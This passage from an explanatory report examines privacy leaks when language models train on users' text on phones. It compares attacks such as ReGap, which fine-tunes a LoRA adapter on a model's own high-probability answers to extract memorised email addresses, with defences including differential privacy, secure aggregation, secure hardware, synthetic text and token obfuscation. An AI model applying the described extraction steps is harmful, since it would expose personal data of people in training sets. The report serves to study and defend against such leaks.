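Janus requires the attacker to have some real records. *Sleeping Secrets* presents ReGap, an attack that requires none. The attacker asks the model for many people's addresses, keeps the 50 answers to which the model gives the highest probability, whether or not they are correct, and trains a LoRA adapter on them. *Sleeping Secrets* tests this on models that had learned 3,000 Enron names and addresses and then trained on Wikipedia text, counting how many of 100 chosen addresses each model produced. For comparison, it also tests training on 50 of the model's answers picked at random.

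| Model | Before | After training on random answers | After ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 23 | 39 | 40 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 42 | 53 | 63 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 55 | 60 | 72 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 21 | 23 | 30 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 52 | 57 | 58 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 40 | 50 | 53 |

The gains range from 6 to 21 percentage points. In the two newest models, which are also close in size to models that run on phones, much of the gain came from training on any of the model's own answers.

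To check whether the model was recovering something it had learned, the researchers added the adapters to a matched GPT-2 model that had never been trained on the 100 pairs. That model produced 13 of the addresses both with and without the adapters, while the model trained on the pairs went from 42 to 63 when they were added. This is good evidence that earlier training on the pairs matters, but the adapters were fitted to the weights of the model trained on them and might do less for any other model, whatever its training data. Running the whole attack from scratch on the model that wasn't trained on the pairs would settle the question.

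ReGap hardly worked when the name gave no clue to the address. When the addresses were random strings, the model produced 1 percent of them both before and after the attack. An earlier version also gained almost nothing on real addresses outside enron.com, where the rate rose from 46 to 46.7 percent. The attack seems to help a model complete a partly memorized address whose form it can partly infer, so a PIN or a random phone number should be much safer.

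Unlearning, which targets specific answers, also made a difference. ReGap moved one model from 71 to 71.3 percent after mild unlearning and left it at 32 percent after stronger unlearning. The test covers only one model and one method, but it suggests that a phone should not rely on newer messages to overwrite a deleted one.

Both attacks require training the model further, so someone who copies an adapter file can use them, but an app that can only send prompts to the model cannot. A developer who trains adapters for a phone's built-in model could try the same attacks on the base model, but the people at risk would be those in the maker's original training data, not the phone's owner.

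### Compared with sending updates

No study described here trains a model on the same messages both ways and compares the leaks, so any comparison has to combine separate experiments.

An attacker who can see a whole update can learn more from it than from a finished adapter. Full-model gradients can let an attacker reconstruct whole batches of text almost word for word, whereas the tests on finished adapters above mostly show that an attacker can recognise a record they already have. The difference is smaller when phones send only adapter updates, which reveal much less. A stored adapter can also reflect months of training sessions, while an update reflects only one.

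If the attacker sees only the finished model, a personal adapter probably leaks more than a shared model, because it has no other users' text to dilute its owner's. In Google's Gboard experiment, the shared model never reproduced a phrase typed on just one phone, whereas Carlini and colleagues extracted real card and social security numbers from small models trained on individual employees' mail.

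Far fewer people can reach a personal adapter that stays on the phone. A server collects updates from many phones, but an intruder has to obtain locally stored adapters one at a time, and anyone who can do that can often read the original messages too. Keeping training on the phone is therefore much safer for most people.

Sending updates off the device would not avoid the other two problems either. Nothing in Goel and colleagues' results suggests that a model trained on many people's conversations would have better judgement, and an attacker can fine-tune a shared model as easily as a personal one.

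Local training protects least against someone close to the owner. A partner who knows the passcode can already read whatever is on the phone, and might also use the adapter to learn about messages the owner deleted to hide them.

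## What the defences do and what they cost

Each defence acts at one stage between the user's text and the finished model. If an update is hidden from the server, the finished model can still reproduce what it learned from that update. Noise that protects the finished model may be added only after the server has received the update, which leaves the update itself exposed.

| Defence | Leak it addresses | What it leaves open |
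|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | A server inspecting single updates | The sum of the updates, and whatever the model learns from it |
| Secure server hardware | Staff or intruders reading data on the server | Flaws in the hardware, and leaks from the finished model |
| Differential privacy for each record | Recognition or extraction of one record | Habits and facts that recur in a person's records |
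| Differential privacy for each user | Leaks of anything found in only one user's data | Facts that many users mention |
| Synthetic training text | Leaks of real text, since the model never trains on it | Traces of any real text that guided the writing |
| Token obfuscation | Gradient inversion | Partial recovery by attackers who know the method |
| Isolation on the phone, such as AISeal | An intruder who controls the rest of the phone | Answers that leave the isolated part |

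### The guarantee of differential privacy

Differential privacy compares two training runs, one with a certain person's data and one without it. Training involves chance, so each run could produce many different models. A training method $M$ satisfies the guarantee if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in this way and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

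The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. Suppose $S$ contains the models that complete "Tomasz starts" with "chemotherapy", and that without Leila's data, training would produce such a model once in 10,000 runs. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, her data can raise this to at most 2.7 in 10,000, because $e^1$ is about 2.7. If $\varepsilon$ is 8, the limit is about 30 percent. If $\varepsilon$ is 10, the calculated limit is above 100 percent, so the guarantee doesn't limit how much her data can raise the probability here.

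The number $\delta$ is roughly the chance that the guarantee fails outright. Google sets it to $10^{-10}$, or one in ten billion.

The guarantee also limits membership inference. Ignoring $\delta$, no attack can multiply the attacker's odds that someone's data was used in training by more than $e^{\varepsilon}$. An attacker who starts out 10 percent sure could become at most 23 percent sure if $\varepsilon$ is 1, but 99.7 percent sure if $\varepsilon$ is 8. These are worst-case limits, and real attacks are usually much less successful. A large $\varepsilon$ therefore gives little assurance that the model is safe, but it does not show that the model leaks.

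The limit holds whatever anyone later does with the model, even if an attacker fine-tunes it to recover memorised training data, as in the Janus and ReGap attacks. Preference training, one of the defences in the Munich hospital study, does not guarantee this.

### Private federated training step by step

*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes how Google adds this guarantee to federated averaging. Each round involves $m$ phones.

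1. Each phone trains the model on its own data and calculates its update $\Delta_i$, the change in every weight.
2. The phone clips the update. If the update's length (the square root of the sum of all the squared changes) exceeds a limit $\zeta$, the phone shrinks the whole update to that length:

$$\Delta'_i = \Delta_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\zeta}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right)$$

3. The server adds up the clipped updates.
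4. The server adds random noise $Z$ to the sum. In the simplest version, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of $\sigma\zeta$, where $\sigma$ is called the noise multiplier.
5. The server divides by $m$ and uses the result to change the model:

$$\tilde\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i} \Delta'_i + Z\right)$$

Suppose the limit on an update's length is 1 and 10,000 phones take part. If Leila's update has a length of 4, her phone shrinks it to a quarter of its size. Her data can then move the sum by at most 1 and the average by at most 0.0001. With a noise multiplier of 7, the noise in each weight of the average has a standard deviation of 0.0007. Even if her whole update went into a single weight, it would change the average there by a seventh of that standard deviation.

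The same noise multiplier would do far more damage in a small group. With 100 phones, the noise in the average would be 0.07 per weight, but with four hospitals it would be 1.75, more than the largest possible update. It is more realistic for hospitals to protect each patient than to protect each hospital as a whole.

Using more phones in each training round allows stronger privacy with little loss of accuracy. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* compares rounds of 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. Both settings added about the same noise to the averaged update, and the final models were about equally accurate on more than three language tasks. The larger rounds gave much stronger privacy but used 13 times as many phones.

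Privacy also depends on how often each phone takes part, because every round reveals a little more. Google's software makes phones wait between rounds, for up to six days in some tasks. If a million phones use a language and each round needs 6,500 of them, every phone would be used once in about 153 rounds. Over 3,000 rounds, each phone might have to take part about 20 times, which weakens the privacy guarantee considerably.

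Google reduces the loss of accuracy by making the noise in each round cancel part of the noise from earlier rounds. The total error in the model then grows more slowly, and the calculation of $\varepsilon$ accounts for the cancellation. A stricter guarantee still lowers accuracy. In a simulation on Stack Overflow posts, McMahan and colleagues found that lowering $\varepsilon$ from 8 to 2 reduced next-word accuracy from about 24.9 to 23.2 percent.

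In this design the server adds the noise after it receives the updates, so the noise protects users from other clients and from anyone with the finished model, but not from the server. A phone can instead add noise before sending anything, but it then has to hide its contribution without help from the other phones. For Gboard's older method of finding new words, Sun and Sun give an $\varepsilon$ of 10 per word against someone who sees individual reports and 0.315 against someone who sees only the totals.

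### Records, users and shared facts

The two datasets in the definition can differ by one record or by everything one person contributed. The choice matters because guarantees weaken when data repeats. If $\varepsilon$ protects one record, then, ignoring $\delta$, the limit for $k$ records together is

$$k\varepsilon$$

Suppose a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.5$ covers each of Leila's messages separately. If 200 of them share the same sign-off, the combined value is 100, which gives no meaningful protection. This is why user inference still worked on the Enron emails after Kandpal and colleagues protected each email individually. Protecting Leila as a user requires clipping everything she contributes in a round as a single update.

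Gboard's guarantee applies per device. It fully protects a person with one phone, but someone who types on a phone and a tablet counts as two participants, so the limit for that person is twice as high.

By the same arithmetic, protecting each user doesn't protect a fact that many of them mention. If 14 people write about Tomasz's illness, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ for each person becomes $\varepsilon = 14$ for the group, and $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million.

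Stricter settings could help Tomasz only by making the model worse at learning anything that 14 people have in common. Sun and Sun describe the guarantee as ensuring that released patterns are common enough across devices. New slang and news of a friend's illness can both meet that condition, and nothing in the mathematics distinguishes between them.

### Gboard's guarantees

Google has the largest known deployment of user-level differential privacy. Its first keyboard model with a formal guarantee, for Spanish in Spain, launched in February 2022 with $\varepsilon = 8.9$. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that by February 2024 more than 30 models in at least 15 countries had guarantees, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69.

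At the low end of that range, 0.994, one person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. At the high end, 13.69, the limit is about 880,000 times. Xu and Zhang call 10 reasonable for machine learning and 1 strong, and cite research suggesting that models may be more private in practice than the formal limit implies.

Later in 2024, McMahan and colleagues tested an improved method of generating the noise on four production models. Google has since adopted it.

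| Language and country | Estimated devices | $\varepsilon$ with earlier methods | $\varepsilon$ with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| Indonesian, Indonesia | 8.9 million | 9.29 | 3.93 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.2 million | 4.82 | 3.46 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.8 million | 11.27 | 10.19 |

The same technology gives weaker protection to speakers in small populations. Doubling the number of phones in each round lowered the figure for Portugal to 8.19. Increasing the number from about 6,500 to 12,000 lowered the figure for Brazil to 0.98.

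Users would hardly notice the loss of accuracy. When Google compared its private models with earlier neural models that had no differential privacy, the share of suggestions that users picked changed by less than half a percent in the United States, Brazil and India. But Google had first trained the private models on public web text, which may have made up for some of the accuracy lost to noise.

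These keyboard models had between about 2 and 6 million weights, while Apple's smaller on-device model has 3 billion. Gboard's results show that the method works for a small model with millions of users, but they are little help in predicting its drawbacks for a large model or one trained on a single phone. With only one participant, user-level noise would have to hide the data the model is supposed to learn from.

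### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is designed to stop the server from seeing individual updates. In the original version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three phones hold the updates 3, 5 and 8, and the arithmetic wraps round at 100, as hours do on a clock. The first and second phones share the number 40, the first and third share 25, and the second and third share 70.

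- The first phone sends $3 + 40 + 25 = 68$.
- The second sends $5 - 40 + 70 = 35$.
- The third sends $8 - 25 - 70 = -87$, which wraps round to 13.

Each message looks random to the server, but the messages add up to 116, which wraps round to 16, the true sum of 3, 5 and 8. The phones round every weight in the update to a whole number, then do the same for each one.

Secure aggregation does not prevent the attack that Shrikanth and colleagues tested, in which the attacker is another client. The attacker needs only the sum of the clients' updates, which it can work out from two successive versions of the model.

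The sum alone can also reveal private information. Sun and Sun describe a version of Gboard's word discovery in which the server sees every new word and its total count, but not who typed it. If one person typed a credit card number, that number would appear in the list. If only one phone in a round trained on the word "Tomasz", the row for that word in a separate input matrix would also be non-zero in the sum. Differential privacy has to deal with such cases.

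Secure aggregation also made training notably slower, according to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. The protocol needed phones to stay online for several exchanges. As of early 2024, Google used it for only two of its next-word prediction models, US English and Spanish in Spain.

A newer protocol needs only one message from each phone. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes its use in measuring how well Android's safety features work. Small groups of phones help decrypt the total, so the server never holds a key that could decrypt a single contribution. So far, this system collects statistics and does not train models.

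### Secure server hardware

Some server processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory designed to be unreadable even to the server's administrators. The processor can also produce a signed fingerprint of the software running inside, so a phone can check what will happen to its data before sending it.

Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, explain how Gboard uses this hardware to find new words. The phone encrypts the words and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process them. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. Google publishes the programs' code and records their fingerprints in a public log, which the phone checks before uploading anything. The approved program counts the words, adds noise to the counts and releases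 only words above a threshold.

This system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, whereas the older method took weeks. Its privacy guarantee is $\varepsilon = \ln 3$ per device per week, so one week's data from a device can make any result at most three times as likely. For a device that contributed every week for a year, the weekly limits could add up to 52 times that $\varepsilon$ in the worst case.

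Google has now extended the approach to training. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training text instead of updates. Training runs entirely in protected hardware, which releases only models with noise added. The server operator never sees an update, so it cannot carry out gradient inversion.

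The program also has to survive crashes without weakening the guarantee. If it could repeat a round and release a second result with fresh noise, an operator could average the two results to remove some of the noise. The key service therefore records what the program has released and blocks a restart from any earlier point.

Collecting the text before training makes training more efficient. For a Japanese model, the old system used 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones over 38 days, because many were never selected or were interrupted. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it. It can also spread out each phone's contributions evenly. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, this reduced the maximum number of times any phone took part from eight to three, so the same privacy guarantee needed only about half as much noise.

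In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new English model did as well as the existing one on typing speed and on how often people corrected words. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

Daly and colleagues also report a threefold improvement in privacy, measured by $\rho$ rather than $\varepsilon$, with $\rho$ falling from 0.641 to 0.215. Judging by other models for which Google has published both values, this corresponds to a drop in $\varepsilon$ from about 7.5 to about 4. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ would fall from about 1,800 to about 60, a large improvement but still well short of the strong guarantee in Brazil.

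The main drawback is that everything a phone contributes now leaves the phone. If the hardware failed, an attacker could get the text itself, whereas under the old system they would have gotten at most some updates. Researchers regularly find side channels, which are ways to infer protected data from clues such as timing, and Gascón and Raykova expect them to find more. To guard against this, their own system keeps each contribution encrypted even inside the hardware, but it can only add numbers, and a training program has to read the text. Daly and colleagues limit the danger with keys that expire, for example after 30 days.

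The system has so far trained models with up to 10 million weights. Larger ones may need protected graphics processors and faster connections between the machines.

### How much private adapters leak

The most detailed evidence on private fine-tuning of larger models comes from an ICLR paper by Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with differential privacy for each record, then attacked them. In the main test, the attacker trains a second model in the same way on other records from the same collection and compares the two models. The table shows the results of membership inference on a model with 1 billion parameters. Guessing would score 0.5.

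| Data and method | No privacy | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, LoRA | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Enron emails, all weights | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Chat dialogues, LoRA | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Chat dialogues, all weights | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that $\varepsilon = 8$ leaves a real risk and recommend values below 0.1. The scores at $\varepsilon = 8$ support the warning, at least against an attacker who has similar records to train on, which for Leila's adapter would mean a good supply of text like hers. Even this weak formal guarantee stopped most of the attack when the attacker could only compare the Enron adapter with its base model. That attacker scored 0.97 without differential privacy and 0.55 at $\varepsilon = 8$.

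The evidence for going below 0.1 is less convincing, because some of the scores at 0.1 are higher than the guarantee allows. If researchers assign records to the training data at random, then, ignoring $\delta$, the expected score of any attack is at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

This limit is 0.9997 for $\varepsilon = 8$ but only 0.525 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The study reports scores of 0.66 on Enron and up to 0.80 on computer code. Something other than memorisation of single records probably contributed, such as a difference between the two groups of records before training or a flaw in the test setup. Some scores rose as the privacy setting became stricter.

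The researchers also found that data similar to the model's original training text leaked more. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the average score was 0.78 for similar data and 0.73 for unfamiliar data. That gap is small, and it reversed when they trained only the model's last layer.

LoRA did well in most comparisons. The attack scored 0.60 against a LoRA model and 0.83 against one with all its weights trained, when both were trained privately and predicted computer code equally well. For planted strings, exposure at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ was about 1.44 bits, the average for a model that has learned nothing about them. The paper contradicts itself on prefix tuning, which trains extra inputs to the model, describing it as the most vulnerable to extraction in one place and the least vulnerable in another.

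Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. Most of the adapted models still reproduced most of the passages that the base model had memorised. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task and the settings, as the Munich hospital tests showed.

### Synthetic training text

A developer can avoid many of these problems by training on invented messages. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, describe how Google does this for Gboard. A large language model selects public web text on topics that people might discuss on their phones and rewrites it as conversations. It also writes chats from scratch, such as a user messaging their family. Google trains its small keyboard models on this text before training them on real typing.

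Before any training on user data, the models that started from synthetic text were 22.8 percent more accurate, in relative terms, at predicting the next word than those that started from ordinary web text. An accuracy of 10 percent, for instance, would rise to about 12.3 percent. After both had trained privately on real typing, the models that started from synthetic text were only slightly more accurate. Xu and Zhang report that private training on user data was still critical for a model good enough to launch. Replacing real text altogether would therefore reduce accuracy, though they do not state by how much.

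Google also uses private models to make synthetic text more realistic. A small model trained with differential privacy on real typing helps score the synthetic messages, and the most realistic ones get more weight when Google fine-tunes its larger proofreading model. The larger model can then learn something about how people type without training on anyone's messages, and the small model's privacy guarantee covers any information about real typing that reaches the larger model through it.

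In April 2025, Apple described a way to compare synthetic emails with real ones on users' devices. Apple writes many synthetic emails on different topics and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It sends these embeddings to some of the devices whose owners share Device Analytics, and each device picks the one closest to a few of its recent emails. Differential privacy hides each device's choice, so Apple learns only which synthetic emails were chosen most often overall. It can use those to produce training or test data.

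This design limits leaks even without the noise, because a device can only choose from messages that Apple wrote. Its choice could reveal that the owner has been writing about hospital appointments, but not a phone number that appears only in the real email. Apple gave no figures for how much the method improved its models or how their accuracy would compare with that of models trained on real emails.

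### Token obfuscation

Another approach is to change the user's text before training. Blanking out identifiers gave little protection in the court-record test. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GHOST, which replaces every token rather than only the identifiers.

For each token, GHOST looks at the 70 or so others with the most similar embeddings and discards those that seem to have the same meaning, such as other forms of the same word. From the rest, it chooses replacements that keep the model's internal states as close as possible to those the original text would produce. If $h^{(l)}(t)$ is the state in layer $l$ for the original text $t$, GHOST looks for the replacement text $t'$ that minimises

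$$\sum_{l} \text{MSE}\big(h^{(l)}(t),\, h^{(l)}(t')\big)$$

where MSE is the average squared difference. In the researchers' example, "The compromise apparently ends six months of stalled negotiations" becomes "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions". The phone then trains on the second sentence, and an attacker who inverts the update recovers that one.

On Enron sentences, GHOST reduced the word-overlap score of the DAGER attack from 1.00 to 0.04 for GPT-2 and from 0.90 to 0.08 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A simpler defence, randomly deleting 99 percent of the gradient, left both scores unchanged. Attackers who knew how GHOST worked and tried to reverse its replacements scored up to 0.29.

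Word overlap also understates how much meaning an attacker can recover. In the example, "ends" became "concluded", "six" became "THREE" and "stalled" became "discouraged", so a reader could guess part of the meaning even though no important word matches. GHOST has no formal guarantee, and nobody has ruled out a stronger attack that recovers more.

The loss of accuracy is often large, though the researchers describe it as slight. A BERT model's accuracy in judging film reviews fell from 92 to 82 percent. For models that write text, Feng and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On Enron emails, perplexity rose from 6.9 to 10.7 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, about the size of model that runs on a phone, and from 3.5 to 15.3 for one with 13 billion.

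For a personal writing assistant, the loss in performance could be larger than these figures, because the assistant is meant to learn the words its owner uses, and GHOST replaces exactly those words.
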